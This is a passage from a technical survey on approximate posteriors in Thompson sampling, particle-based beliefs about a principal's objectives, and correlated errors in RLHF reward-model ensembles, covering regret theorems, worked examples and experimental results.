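| Wide (4.5²) | 40% | 43% |

The exact agent soon tries arm 1. A typical reward of 0.6 raises its estimate of that arm from 0.1 to about 0.53, so one trial is nearly enough to judge the arm. The narrow agent would take about 260 steps on average to try arm 1, and in roughly two out of three runs it would not try it in the first 100 steps.

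Phan and colleagues ran each version 1,000 times for 100 steps. Both distorted versions had higher regret than exact sampling. The wide one picked arm 2 too often, but its data still showed that arm 1 was better. The narrow one mostly picked arm 2, and after 100 steps the exact posterior computed from its data still allowed for either arm being better.

### How a narrow belief stops the evidence

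The narrow agent in the example would eventually try arm 1, because a Gaussian never rules anything out completely. Theorem 2 concerns an approximation that does rule some possibilities out. It applies for any α below 1 to a problem with two arms, where arm 1 is better. The arms have unknown means M₁ and M₂, and the theorem assumes that M₂ and the difference M₁ − M₂ are independent under the prior.

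1. At each step the approximation takes the exact posterior, deletes every hypothesis in which arm 1 is better, and rescales the rest.
2. Every hypothesis the agent can draw now ranks arm 2 first, so the agent always picks arm 2.
3. The rewards from arm 2 are evidence about M₂. By the independence assumption they carry no information about M₁ − M₂, so the exact posterior probability that arm 2 is better stays at its prior value z.
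4. The divergence therefore stays constant too. For α = 0 it is log(1/z), and for other values of α below 1 it is (1 − z^α)/(α(1 − α)).

If z is 0.8, then at every step the divergence is 0.22 and the agent loses the full difference between the arms. The same formula gave 0.36 for the desk-clearing robot whose Gaussian kept only the 0.7 peak.

The agent makes no mistake with the evidence it has. The exact posterior, computed from the same history, would still give arm 1 a 20% chance of being better. The error persists because the agent never collects the evidence that would make Π concentrate. If Π did concentrate, a bound on KL(Q, Π) would force Q towards it.

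Small errors cause linear regret only under certain priors. Keeping the divergence below 0.05 requires z to be above 0.95, which means the prior must already strongly favor the wrong arm. If the prior favors that arm less strongly, the approximation needs a larger error to drop the better arm.

The independence assumption would hold if the assistant thought of a hotel's value as a guesthouse's value plus an unrelated premium, but it fails in the two-armed example, where the arms have independent priors. Learning that arm 2 is worth only 0.5 raises the probability that arm 1 is better from 13% to 21%. The probability then stays at 21% however often the agent picks arm 2, so an approximation that deleted the region where arm 1 is better could still keep its divergence near log(1/0.79), or 0.24. The loop breaks if arm 2's rewards can show that arm 1 is better. As Phan and colleagues note, the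 exact posterior could then move almost entirely into the deleted region, and for α ≤ 0 the divergence would go to infinity.

### When the approximation explores too much

Theorem 1 covers the opposite error, for α above 0. It requires only that the prior gives arm 2 some chance of being better. For any ε, an approximation can shift a fixed share of probability from the hypotheses that favour arm 1 to those that favour arm 2 and still stay within ε. At α = 1 this share can be 1 − e^(−ε), so with ε = 0.1 the agent picks the worse arm in at least 9.5% of steps, however long it runs. Regret would still grow linearly even if the agent used the approximation for only a tenth of the steps and something better for the rest.

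Here the agent sees plenty of evidence on both arms, and the exact posterior settles on the right arm. More exploration wouldn't help, because the approximation doesn't track the exact posterior. The wide Gaussian in the example is a milder case. Its factor of 4.5² multiplies a covariance that shrinks as evidence comes in, so its excess exploration should fade.

### Forced exploration

A lack of evidence has a simple remedy, which is to make the agent try things it sees no reason to try. In Theorem 3 the agent picks an arm uniformly at random with probability pₜ at step t, and otherwise samples from its approximate posterior. The theorem guarantees sublinear regret for any number of arms and any error bound ε, however large, provided that:

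- α is 0 or below
- pₜ shrinks to zero, so that the forced steps don't themselves cause linear regret
- the sum of all the pₜ is infinite, so that the agent never stops trying each arm
- either the prior over the arms' means is an uncorrelated Gaussian and rewards are Gaussian with a known common variance, or rewards come from a standard one-parameter family (such as yes/no outcomes) and the prior density is bounded above and away from zero on a bounded range

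A schedule of pₜ = 1/t satisfies the conditions on pₜ, since its sum grows like log t. With a fixed pₜ of 1%, the agent would keep losing reward to forced steps forever. A schedule of 1/t² would produce fewer than two forced steps in total on average, which is too few to guarantee anything.

The proof uses Russo's earlier result that if the agent keeps trying every arm, the exact posterior probability of the best arm goes to 1. At that point, the first row and last column of the table of errors no longer matter. With α ≤ 0, if an approximation kept a fixed weight on a wrong arm, its divergence from the exact posterior would keep growing and eventually exceed ε, so its probability for the best arm must also go to 1.

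Forced exploration works only if the approximation stays within some ε of the exact posterior. An agent that refits its belief to all the evidence can meet this condition, but one that treats its last narrow Gaussian as the new prior may drift beyond any ε. The theorem also gives no convergence rate, so regret per step could take a long time to approach zero.

### Fifty arms

Phan and colleagues then tested two common approximations on a problem with 50 arms. They drew the arms' true means from a Gaussian prior with correlated arms, added reward noise with a variance of 1, and averaged 1,000 runs of 3,000 steps. One approximation was mean-field variational inference, with the variance formula 1/(Σ⁻¹)ₖₖ. (The paper describes this as minimizing KL(Π, Q), but the formula minimizes KL(Q, Π), the case α = 0.)

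The other was ensemble sampling, which Lu and Van Roy proposed in *Ensemble Sampling* (2017) for models too complex for exact inference. The agent starts with several models drawn from the prior. At each step it picks one at random and takes the action that is best under that model. It then updates every model on the observed reward, adding separate random noise for each so that they don't all converge on the same answer. In linear Gaussian problems, each model would be an independent draw from the exact posterior if the sequence of actions were fixed in advance. But the agent uses the models to choose its actions, so this no longer holds. Phan and colleagues used five models, so the agent could choose from at most five of the 50 arms at each step.

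Both approximations had higher regret than exact Thompson sampling, and forced exploration lowered their regret. The forcing rate at step t was 50/t. If the agent explores at random for the first 50 steps, where this rate is at least 1, it makes about 250 forced picks in 3,000 steps, or about five per arm. Theorem 3 does not cover the correlated Gaussian prior used here, so the improvement suggests that forced exploration works somewhat more widely than the theorem guarantees.

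The experiment is an unusually hard case for mean-field inference, though. Its prior covariance matrix is nearly singular, with typical correlations of about 0.75. By a rough calculation, each arm starts with an exact variance of about 1/3, which mean-field inference shrinks to about 1/600 on average.

### Swapping exact inference into one half of the loop

An approximate posterior could raise regret because the agent chooses poorly from good data or because it gathers poor data. To separate these effects, Phan and colleagues used one method to choose the actions that counted towards regret and another to gather the data.

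| Approximation | Approximate choices, data from exact sampling | Exact choices, data from the approximation |
|---|---|---|
| Wide Gaussian, two arms | little change in regret | same regret as exact sampling |
| Narrow Gaussian, ensembles, mean-field | regret falls significantly | about as much regret as the approximation alone |

The wide Gaussian gathers perfectly good data and then chooses badly, which is why forced exploration didn't help it. For the narrow approximations, most of the harm is in the data. Even a sampler with the exact posterior did badly when it had to rely on what they had collected. (With two arms it did slightly better than the narrow approximation, which Phan and colleagues put down to there being only one other arm to explore.)

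This is good evidence for the loop in Theorem 2, because it comes from approximations that people use. In the swap, the exact sampler's choices counted towards regret but were never added to the data, so the result doesn't show that an agent couldn't recover after switching to exact inference. An agent that switched for good would learn from its own choices and should recover.

### When a trial can do harm

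Regret analysis treats a bad trial as a bounded loss that the agent can make up later. But when an agent works for someone, a trial might be sending an email or deleting a folder. Forced exploration picks such actions at random, even ones the agent has good reason to think are terrible.

Suppose an agent has ten possible actions and acts 1,000 times. It has settled on an action that is 0.1 worse than the best each time, for a total loss of 100. One of the other actions is destructive and loses 500 each time it is taken. With pₜ = 1/t, the agent makes about 7.5 forced trials, of which 0.75 on average are destructive. The expected loss from those is about 370, much more than the loss from keeping the inferior action. A slower schedule would only postpone the problem, because Theorem 3 holds only if the forced trials continue forever and include every action. The theorem wouldn't apply if the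 harm were irreversible, because it assumes the same choice is available at every step.

The agent could instead ask how the principal would value an action. In principle this should work just as well, because the proof needs a steady supply of evidence about each arm, however the agent gets it. If an answer were as informative as a trial and each interruption counted as a loss of 1, the same schedule would result in a loss of about 7.5. The agent would have to ask even when it, like the desk-clearing robot, saw no value in asking.

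But an answer is often less useful than a trial. People can't always predict whether they will like something, and if the agent misjudges how reliable their answers are, more questions could make it confidently wrong. The agent can also ask only about actions it has thought of. Trying the harmless actions and asking about the rest would save some interruptions, but an agent with too narrow a belief could be wrong about which actions are harmless. There seems to be no published experiment on forcing the agent to ask questions in this setting, and Phan and colleagues do not consider harmful trials.

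### Later theory

An agent should need no forced exploration if its approximate posterior can neither drop nor overweight any region. *Generalized Bayesian Upper Confidence Bound with Approximate Inference for Bandit Problems* (Huang, Lam and colleagues, 2022) proves a version of this for yes/no rewards, with the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the approximate and exact posteriors bounded in both directions for every arm. The agent picks the arm with the highest upper quantile instead of drawing at random, and its regret grows roughly as √T over T steps. The paper also shows that a bound on KL(Π, Q) alone isn't enough for either this method or Thompson sampling.

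Huang, Lam and Zhang (2024), in *Bayesian Bandit Algorithms with Approximate Inference in Stochastic Linear Bandits*, extend the idea to linear bandits, where an action's reward is a weighted sum of d known features and the agent has to learn the weights. Thompson sampling keeps its usual regret bound, of order d^(3/2)·√T up to logarithms, if two α-divergences stay bounded, one with α above 1 and the other with α below 0, but the constants can get much worse. The bound depends on the chance that a draw is optimistic by a set amount in any given direction, which is about 16% for an exact Gaussian. If the divergence with α = 2 can be as large as 1, the guaranteed chance falls to 0.8%, and one factor in the bound rises from about 6 to about 119. In their simulations, a diagonal approximation that takes less compute did about as well as exact inference, but the ten available actions changed at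 random at every step, which probably forced the agent to explore anyway.

These theorems give little assurance about standard variational inference, which minimizes only one direction of the divergence and may leave the other infinite. *Isoperimetry is All We Need* (2024) notes that approximate samplers generally lack regret guarantees, though some recent methods have them. *Thompson Sampling via Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) bounds the regret of an approximate sampling policy in terms of how far the policy is from the exact solution of its variational problem.

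Even the exact posterior may be too narrow for worst-case guarantees, so standard proofs for linear Thompson sampling deliberately widen it. *Posterior Tempering Explains Variance Inflation in Linear and Generalized Linear Thompson Sampling* (Mallick, 2026) does this by giving each observation only a fraction of its normal weight. A fraction proportional to 1/d yields the best known upper bound on regret, but a matching lower bound shows that regret then grows like d^(3/2)·√T. *Variance-sensitive Thompson sampling for generalised linear bandits, revisited* (2026) takes another approach, similar to forced exploration at the start. It assumes a warm-up period and bounds the regret after it, in a setting that includes yes/no feedback.

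Ensemble sampling took longer to analyse. Lu and Van Roy's original bound allowed for a loss per step that shrinks as the ensemble grows. For a problem with 50 arms and 3,000 steps, the bound requires about 400,000 models to keep this loss to a tenth of the gap between the best and worst arms. *Sharp analysis of linear ensemble sampling* (Janz, Akhavan and Szepesvári, 2026) lists the proof as incorrect, and *An Analysis of Ensemble Sampling* (2022) also mentions technical issues with it. Phan and colleagues relied on Lu and Van Roy's analysis to argue that forced exploration rescues small ensembles, so the problems with the proof affect that argument but not their simulations. *Ensemble sampling for linear bandits* (2023) gave the first rigorous result for small ensembles, though its regret bound is looser than the one for Thompson sampling.

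Janz and colleagues close that gap for linear bandits with an ensemble whose size is of order d·log T. They also prove that with d/2 models or fewer, regret can grow linearly with time. Suppose the agent can choose any action in a d-dimensional ball. The starting models span at most d/2 dimensions, and each action points along one of them. The rewards from those actions move the models only within the same span, so the agent never tries anything outside it. If the principal's true weights point in a random direction, the agent loses on average at least 29% of the best possible reward at every step.

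In *Linear Ensemble Sampling with Smaller Ensembles*, Hwang and Oh (2026) redraw the models' random perturbations whenever the evidence in some direction has roughly doubled, which also takes the models out of the span they started in. A smaller ensemble, of order d·log d + d·log log T, then suffices for the same regret rate. In their experiments, much smaller ensembles performed comparably to existing methods.

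## Particle Thompson sampling with a fixed list of hypotheses

Particle methods, which reweight a finite list of hypotheses, can be overconfident because of the hypotheses the list leaves out. *Regenerative Particle Thompson Sampling* (Zhou, Hajek and colleagues, 2024) analyses Thompson sampling with a list that never changes. Its results are for bandit problems, so they carry over to a principal's objective only under the same conditions as Phan and colleagues' theorems.

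### The algorithm

Each hypothesis on the list, called a particle, is a complete guess at the unknown values, such as how likely the principal is to approve of each kind of booking. The N particles start with equal weights of 1/N. At each step the agent picks an action by Thompson sampling, with the weights as its posterior. It then multiplies every particle's weight by the probability which that particle gave to the outcome, and rescales the weights so that they add up to 1:

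wₜ,ᵢ ∝ wₜ₋₁,ᵢ · P(Yₜ | Aₜ, θ⁽ⁱ⁾)

Here θ⁽ⁱ⁾ is particle i, Aₜ is the action at step t and Yₜ is its outcome. The method works for any problem in which the agent can calculate these probabilities. The update applies Bayes' rule exactly, so all the error comes from the list. If the list includes the truth, an earlier theorem that Zhou and colleagues cite shows that, with high probability, the number of inferior actions in T steps is at most a constant plus a multiple of log T. They don't assume that the list includes the truth, because a finite list will practically never contain the true values of continuous quantities.

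### Which particles survive

Whether a particle gains or loses weight depends on how well it predicts the outcomes of the actions the agent takes. Zhou and colleagues collect this information in a drift matrix D, with one row and one column per particle:

Dᵢⱼ = −KL(P(· | A(i), θ*), P(· | A(i), θ⁽ʲ⁾))

θ* is the truth and A(i) is the action that particle i recommends. The entry is the expected change in the logarithm of particle j's weight when the agent draws particle i, leaving out a term that is the same for every j and disappears in the rescaling. An entry of 0 means that particle j predicts the outcomes of that action perfectly.

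Let πᵢ be the long-run average weight of particle i, and S the set of particles whose weight does not die away. The survival condition is

arg max(πD) = {i : πᵢ > 0} = S

The surviving particles must all predict equally well on average over the mix of actions the agent ends up taking, and every other particle must predict worse. The weights of those other particles shrink exponentially. The proof assumes that no outcome is more probable under one particle than under another by more than a fixed factor, and that the run settles into a stable long-run pattern.

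Such ties rarely happen by chance. For a bandit with K arms, yes/no rewards and particles drawn uniformly at random, Zhou and colleagues prove under the same assumptions that at most K particles survive. A list of 10,000 particles for a two-armed problem would therefore shrink to one or two. The surviving particles may be badly wrong about actions the agent has stopped taking, because the condition gives those actions no weight.

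### Why the average regret may never reach zero

Suppose a travel assistant can book a hotel or a guesthouse, and the principal either approves or doesn't. The assistant's list has two particles, and neither is correct.

| | Approval rate, hotel | Approval rate, guesthouse | Best booking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 0.8 | 0.6 | hotel |
| Particle 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | hotel |
| Particle 2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | guesthouse |

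The drifts of the two particles are 0 and −0.83 when the assistant books a hotel, and −0.38 and −0.10 when it books a guesthouse. Each particle is the better predictor for the booking it recommends, so drawing a particle tends to raise that particle's weight. Zhou and colleagues call this a self-reinforcing pair and prove that one of the two always ends up with all the weight, but chance determines which one.

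In this example every review multiplies or divides the odds between the particles by 4, which makes the chances easy to calculate. The assistant settles on hotels in about 80% of runs and on guesthouses in the other 20%, where it loses 0.2 approvals per booking forever. Thousands of reviews show that particle 2 overrates guesthouses, but particle 1 underrates them by more, so the odds keep shifting towards particle 2. Forced exploration at a rate that shrinks to zero wouldn't help, because hotels would have to make up more than a quarter of bookings for the evidence to favour particle 1.

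Regret can also stay linear when neither particle ends up with all the weight. Suppose the true approval rates are 0.8 for hotels and 0.6 for guesthouses. Particle 1 puts them at 0.95 and 0.6, and particle 2 puts them at 0.8 and 0.9, so each overrates only the booking it recommends. When hotels disappoint, weight shifts to particle 2, and when guesthouses disappoint, it shifts back. The weights never settle, but Zhou and colleagues prove that for such pairs the share of each action converges to the point where both particles predict equally well. Here that is 69% hotels, with an average loss of 0.06 approvals per booking.

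Longer lists help, though the guarantees are weak. For two arms and randomly drawn particles, Zhou and colleagues argue that the average regret will very probably end up close to either zero or the full gap between the arms. They expect the bad outcome to become rare as the number of particles, N, grows, but have no proof. Their result is firmer for particles that form a grid, with √N values for each arm. If N is large enough, the average regret then reaches zero with probability at least 1 − 2e^(−Δ√N/2), where Δ is the gap. For a gap of 0.1, a 95% guarantee takes about 5,500 particles. Both results depend on a conjecture about which particles survive in longer lists. Grids also grow exponentially with the number of arms, so with 30 arms, even two values for each would require over a billion particles.

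### An objective that never made the list

Suppose the exact posterior over what a traveller wants assigns 55% to saving money, 40% to saving time and 5% to keeping emissions low. If the agent draws N particles from it independently, each draw misses the emissions objective with probability 0.95, so all N miss it with probability 0.95^N.

| Particles | Chance that the 5% objective is missing |
|---|---|
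| 10 | 60% |
| 20 | 36% |
| 50 | 8% |
| 100 | 0.6% |

If particles are drawn independently, it takes 90 of them to bring the chance of missing an objective that should have 5% probability below 1%, and 459 for an objective that should have 1% probability. With five particles, as in Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' question-answering tests, independent draws would miss the 5% objective 77% of the time, though this figure may not apply to particles that a language model proposes.

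An agent can fail to ask a useful question because one objective is missing from its list. Suppose a cheap flight is worth +5 to a thrifty traveller, +1 to a hurried one and −20 to one who wants low emissions, and booking nothing is worth 0. A truthful answer about what the traveller wants would avoid a 5% chance of losing 20, so it adds 1 to the expected value. If asking subtracts 0.5, the agent should ask. But if low emissions is missing from the list, the flight is better than booking nothing under every remaining objective, so asking seems worthless. An agent with 20 particles would miss low emissions, and so skip the question, 36% of the time.

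Later evidence can't correct the omission. Suppose the traveller twice chooses a train that is slower and more expensive than the flight. Someone who wants low emissions would make each choice with probability 0.8, a thrifty traveller with probability 0.1 and a hurried one with probability 0.02.

| Objective | Exact, before | Exact, after | Incomplete list, before | Incomplete list, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
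| Thrift | 55% | 15% | 58% | 97% |
| Hurry | 40% | 0.4% | 42% | 3% |
| Low emissions | 5% | 85% | 0% | 0% |

An objective that is not on the list has zero weight, and no evidence can raise it. Even if the traveller said "I want low emissions", the agent would only shift weight towards whichever listed objective made that sentence most likely. In the example, the agent becomes almost certain of thrift even though the traveller's choices are evidence against it, because hurry explains those choices even worse.

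The rescaling step hides how badly the whole list fits the traveller's choices. Before rescaling, the incomplete list gives the two choices a joint probability of 0.6%, compared with 3.8% under the exact belief. An agent that recorded this number could notice when answers were repeatedly improbable under every particle. It would still have to work out whether an objective was missing or its model of the traveller's choices was wrong.

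### Effective sample size

The concentration of weight on a few particles is called weight degeneracy. The usual measure of it is the effective sample size:

ESS = 1 / Σ wᵢ²

The effective sample size equals N when all N particles have equal weight and 1 when one particle has all the weight. *MapReduce Particle Filtering with Exact Resampling and Deterministic Runtime* (2017) explains that many particle methods resample when this number drops below a threshold, deleting low-weight particles and copying high-weight ones.

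Suppose the agent's 100 particles contain 55 copies of thrift, 40 of hurry and 5 of low emissions. After the two train choices, each low-emissions particle has a weight of about 0.17 and each thrift particle about 0.003. The ESS is about 6.9, so the list is about as informative as seven equally weighted draws. According to *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support* (2026), the ESS typically falls quickly as the numbers of observations and unknown quantities grow.

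But a high ESS doesn't mean that the belief is right. A list with 58 copies of thrift, 42 of hurry and none of low emissions has an ESS of about 61 after the same two choices. That is nine times the ESS of the first list, even though only the first list's belief found the true objective, low emissions. *How to avoid the curse of dimensionality* (2017) points out that the ESS depends only on the weights, not on where the particles are. Resampling would bring the first list's ESS back up to 100 without adding any new objective. *Learning to Bias* (2026) therefore reports ESS alongside measures of accuracy.

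### Replacing the particles that die out

Zhou and colleagues fix this by replacing particles that have very little weight. When the lightest 80% of the list has a combined weight of 0.1% or less, the agent deletes those particles and draws the same number of new ones from a bell curve. The curve is centred on the weighted average of the current particles, and its variance is the same in every direction, equal to the average variance of the current belief. The new particles together get 1% of the total weight. Zhou and colleagues keep the other 20% of the list partly because a good particle can temporarily have a low weight by bad luck.

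They compared fixed and regenerated lists in simulation. In the network problem, an operator builds a connection from one resource block in each of three domains. Two unknown values determine each block's delay.

| Problem | Unknown values | Runs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 arms with success rates from 0.51 to 0.60 | 10 | 200 | less regret with regeneration |
| 100 arms with success rates from 0.5 to 0.7 | 100 | 200 | less regret with regeneration |
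| Pick 5 of 100 arms, reward if any succeeds; rates from 0.3 to 0.8 | 100 | 200 | less regret with regeneration |
| Network, 10 particles per block | 18 | 100 | both poor and erratic |
| Network, 100 particles per block | 18 | 100 | both effective, no obvious gain from regeneration |

In the network problem, 10 particles for each of the nine blocks combine into a billion possible hypotheses, yet both methods still did poorly. The number of combinations probably matters less than whether any of a block's ten particles is close to that block's true values. The starting particles in these simulations were spread over the whole range of possible values, so the results show that regeneration improves a coarse list, but not that it can find an objective far from everything on the list.

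One weakness is that the agent replaces particles only when the weight is concentrated, regardless of how well the particles fit. In the travel example without low emissions, the lightest 80 of the 100 particles still hold about two-thirds of the weight after the two train choices, so the agent would replace none of them, even though its belief is badly wrong.

Suppose it did replace them and represented each objective by three weights, for price, time and emissions. Thrift is (1, 0, 0), hurry is (0, 1, 0) and low emissions is (0, 0, 1). With 97% of the weight on thrift, the new particles would cluster around thrift with a standard deviation of about 0.135 in each direction. Low emissions would be more than seven standard deviations away in both price and emissions, so a new particle would practically never land there.

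The agent might still reach a distant objective in stages. Some new particles would put a little weight on emissions, which none of the originals did. If they explained the traveller's next choices better than thrift, they would gain weight and pull the centre of the next batch towards low emissions. (The small ensembles in Janz and colleagues' counterexample could not leave their starting span in this way.) But if these intermediate objectives fit worse than thrift, they die out before the agent reaches the distant one. The search is also narrowest when the belief has collapsed onto a single objective, which is when a missing objective does most harm.

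Regeneration also needs relevant evidence. Once the assistant in the earlier example books only guesthouses, new particles can correct its estimate of them from 0.8 to 0.6. But it gets no reviews of hotels, so it has no evidence to raise its estimate of hotels from 0.2.

Drawing the new particles from the original distribution would reach distant objectives more reliably. Eighty fresh draws would miss an objective with a 5% prior probability only 1.7% of the time. Even if only one draw was low emissions and it started with an eightieth of the 1%, it would outweigh thrift after five more choices of the expensive train. But most fresh draws would be useless, particularly when there are many unknown values. Zhou and colleagues leave regeneration methods with theoretical guarantees to future work.

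### Particle beliefs in planners

Particle beliefs are also common in planning under partial observability, where an agent has to act without seeing the full state. The hidden part can include a person's goal. Silver and Veness introduced POMCP, a widely used planner, in *Monte-Carlo Planning in Large POMDPs*. It simulates possible futures from a set of unweighted particles. After a real action and observation, it keeps the simulated states whose observation matched the real one. *Increasing the Value of Information During Planning in Uncertain Environments* (2024) notes that this belief becomes exact as the number of particles goes to infinity.

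With a limited number of particles, the planner can run out of ones that match its observations, which is known as particle deprivation. To keep POMCP competitive with the other methods in its experiments, *Missingness-MDPs* (2026) gave it the true belief whenever an unseen observation made its own belief collapse. Nobody could give the true belief to an assistant that had lost track of what its principal wanted. But an empty particle set is easy to detect, and an assistant could treat it as a reason to ask. A weighted list of hypotheses never empties when answers are treated as noisy, so it gives no such warning.

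Planners usually replenish their particles, and the method they use affects which actions they choose. *POMP++* (2021) studies a robot that discovers new possible locations for an object while searching unfamiliar rooms. Standard POMCP replenishes its particles from the previous belief, which strongly favours locations already in that belief and discourages the robot from investigating new ones. This is close to premature commitment, though the uncertainty is about where an object is rather than what a person wants.

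A more thorough fix is to draw new hypotheses from the posterior given the agent's whole history, so they don't have to resemble the surviving ones. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning in Factored POMDPs* (2018) does this for an agent learning how its environment works. Without this step, the particles converged on a single model structure that was inconsistent with the true posterior, and the agent performed poorly. The drawback is that the agent has to store its history and do more computation.

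Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, adapt POMCP for a robot that is uncertain about a person's goal. The two prepare a meal together, but only the person knows the recipe and can't name it, so the robot has to infer it from the ingredients the person adds. With four recipes and four ingredients, the adapted planner earned an average of 0.63 out of 1 after 30,000 simulations, compared with 0.43 for ordinary POMCP. The improvement came from a more efficient way to predict the person's actions, not from a better belief about the recipe.

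In a smaller version with two recipes, the optimal robot first adds meat, which both recipes need, then waits to infer from the person's move which one they want. The person adds tomatoes if they want soup and does nothing if they want a sandwich. A robot whose particles no longer included soup would have no reason to look for that signal. But Malik and colleagues started the robot with equal belief in every recipe and did not test what happens when one is missing. They also limited their study with 12 people to two-step tasks, because longer tasks would have required POMCP, whose approximation errors could have confounded the comparison. The robot could not ask questions in any of these experiments, so they do not show whether particle deprivation makes an assistant ask less.

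## Reward-model ensembles that start from one pretrained model

Like a list of particles, an ensemble is a finite set of guesses at the objective, and it can be overconfident when every guess contains the same mistake. Developers of language models face this problem in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, and a reward model, usually a language model whose last layer outputs a single score, learns to score the preferred response higher. Training then adjusts the policy, the language model that writes the responses, to earn high scores. Developers can train an ensemble of reward models on the same comparisons and use the disagreement among them to choose which responses people compare next, or to keep the policy from relying on doubtful scores.

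When the reward models agree on a wrong score, a system that chooses questions will ask about the wrong responses, but it still learns something from people's answers. A policy in training gets no such answers, so it moves further towards responses that every reward model overrates.

### How the members come to differ

Pretraining a language model costs far more than adapting one, so the members usually have most of their training in common. Developers make them differ in four main ways, often in combination:

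- **Final layer.** Each member starts from the same pretrained network with its own random final layer. Developers then train the whole network or freeze everything below that layer.
- **Data resampling.** Each member trains on its own random sample of the comparisons.
- **Fine-tuning seed.** The random choices during training on the comparisons differ.
- **Pretraining seed.** Each member is a separate language model, with its own random starting weights and its own sample of text.

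Only the last method gives the members separate pretraining. With the others, they judge responses using features they all inherited. This is easiest to see when the network below the final layer is frozen. The network turns a prompt and response into a vector z, and member i scores it as wᵢ · z, where wᵢ is its final layer. For two responses with vectors z₁ and z₂, the members' disagreement about the difference in score is

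Var(wᵢ · (z₁ − z₂)) = (z₁ − z₂)ᵀ C (z₁ − z₂)

where C is the covariance of the weights across members. If the frozen network gives a correct proof and a subtly wrong one nearly the same vector, this variance is close to zero. No member can tell the proofs apart, and the ensemble shows no doubt. Training the whole network relaxes this limit, but the members still start from the same features.

### What shared errors do to the spread

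Let each member's error on a response have variance s², and let the errors of any two members have correlation r. Each error then splits into a common part with variance r·s² and a private part with variance (1 − r)·s². The members differ only in the private part, so the expected variance among them is

spread = s²(1 − r)

Averaging M members shrinks the private part and leaves the common part intact:

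error variance of the average = s²(r + (1 − r)/M)

| Correlation r | Spread | Error variance of the average, 10 members | Same, 100 members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 s² | 0.10 s² | 0.01 s² |
| 0.5 | 0.50 s² | 0.55 s² | 0.505 s² |
| 0.9 | 0.10 s² | 0.91 s² | 0.901 s² |
| 0.99 | 0.01 s² | 0.991 s² | 0.9901 s² |

When the correlation between members' errors is r = 0.9, the expected variance among ten members is only a tenth of a single member's error variance, but their average still has 91% of that error variance. Adding ninety more members would lower the 91% by only about one percentage point and would not change the expected variance among members.

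Some correlation between members' errors is normal. If the members were independent draws from the exact posterior, r would be 0.5, because the truth would behave like one more draw and every member's error is measured against it. The ensemble's spread would then roughly match the error of its average. A large ensemble is overconfident when r is above 0.5, and its members have collapsed when r is close to 1.

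The effect on asking can be large. Suppose the ensemble's average rates an action 1 above the safe default, s² is 4, r is 0.9, there are ten members, and the agent has no other evidence. The error variance of the average is 3.64, but the spread, which is the reported variance, is only 0.4. By the Gaussian formula from the desk example, a truthful answer adds 0.36 to expected value under the correct variance and 0.015 under the reported one, before subtracting any loss from asking. If that loss is 0.1, the agent wrongly acts without asking.

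The same ensemble also tends to overrate the response a policy picks for having the highest score of several. If true quality and each member's errors both have variance 1, and the errors are Gaussian and unrelated to quality, then 0.91/1.91, or 48%, of the apparent gain from picking is error, however many responses there are. If the members' errors were independent of each other, it would be 9%. Subtracting the spread from each score wouldn't help here, because the spread is no larger on average for the overrated responses.

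### Choosing questions by disagreement

An early test of such ensembles on language tasks gave a negative result. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, built ensembles of reward models for summaries of Reddit posts. Each member started from the same pretrained model, added a new random final layer and trained on about half of the comparisons. The main experiment used a model with 417 million parameters, which is small by today's standards.

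At each step the system drew 16 comparisons at random from a large pool and revealed the human answer to one of them, until it had 4,096 answers. Gleave and Irving tried four ways of choosing:

- at random
- the comparison whose predicted answer was closest to 50–50
- the one with the highest score from a randomly drawn member, a form of Thompson sampling
- the one on which the members' predicted probabilities varied most

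Over five runs of each, none of the last three led to significantly better accuracy than random choice.

Poor uncertainty estimates were one possible reason, but the selection rules might also have been bad, or the comparisons might all have been about equally informative. To test the estimates, Gleave and Irving trained one model on the full set of human answers and treated its predictions as the truth. They then trained ensembles on answers sampled from that model and checked whether the members disagreed more where the ensemble was further from the truth. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was at most 0.36, which explains about 13% of the variance. The ensemble's average predictions were still well calibrated. When it gave a summary a 70% chance of winning, the summary won about 70% of the time, so an ordinary calibration check would not have revealed that disagreement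 was a poor guide to error.

A selection rule uses only the ranking of the comparisons, so a spread that was too small by the same factor everywhere would not have changed which ones were selected. The low rank correlation means that the spread was also a poor indicator of where the ensemble was wrong.

The correlation rose from 0.25 with three members to 0.36 with 42, and Gleave and Irving suggest that thousands might be enough. The formula gives reason to doubt this. If the scores are Gaussian, a variance estimated from three members has a standard error about as large as the variance itself. With 42 members, the standard error is about 22% of the variance, so adding more members would remove little noise and would not reveal the error they share.

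Gleave and Irving suspected that shared pretraining was the cause, but they did not test ensembles whose members were pretrained separately. They point out that Christiano and colleagues had found a similar selection rule helpful in about three-quarters of robotics and Atari tasks, where the networks were not built on a pretrained language model. That fits their suspicion, but those tasks also differ from theirs in many other ways.

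### Training against separately pretrained members

A year later, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) varied the pretraining in *Helping or Herding?*, though they studied optimization and not the choice of questions. They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters), changing only the random seed. They then fine-tuned each model five times per task, giving 25 reward models for each task and size.

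The 25 models were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons. At 3 billion parameters, their accuracy on summaries averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. They differed much more about which of 64 candidate summaries was best. Two models with the same pretraining chose the same one 43% of the time, and two with different pretraining did so 26% of the time.

Shared pretraining can hide much of a reward model's error. When one of the largest models picked the best of 64 summaries, it scored its pick 2.21 higher than a random summary. The difference was 1.96 when scored by models with the same pretraining, and 1.68 when scored by models with different pretraining. Based on the scores from models with different pretraining, at least 0.53 of the apparent gain was error. The scores from models with the same pretraining revealed only 0.25, less than half of that.

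Eisenstein and colleagues next formed ensembles of five reward models and used them in two ways. In best-of-n, the policy writes n responses and returns the one with the highest ensemble score. In reinforcement learning, the policy trains on the ensemble's scores, minus a penalty for moving away from its starting point. The table shows results for summaries when the ensemble score is the mean of its members' scores. A larger T5 reward model judged the outputs. The win rate is against the starting policy. The reinforcement-learning runs used the weakest penalty.

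| Size | Best-of-64 win rate: one model | Shared pretraining | Separate pretraining | Score after RL: one model | Shared pretraining | Separate pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 220M | 68.5% | 70.0% | 72.1% | −1.78 | −1.31 | −0.82 |
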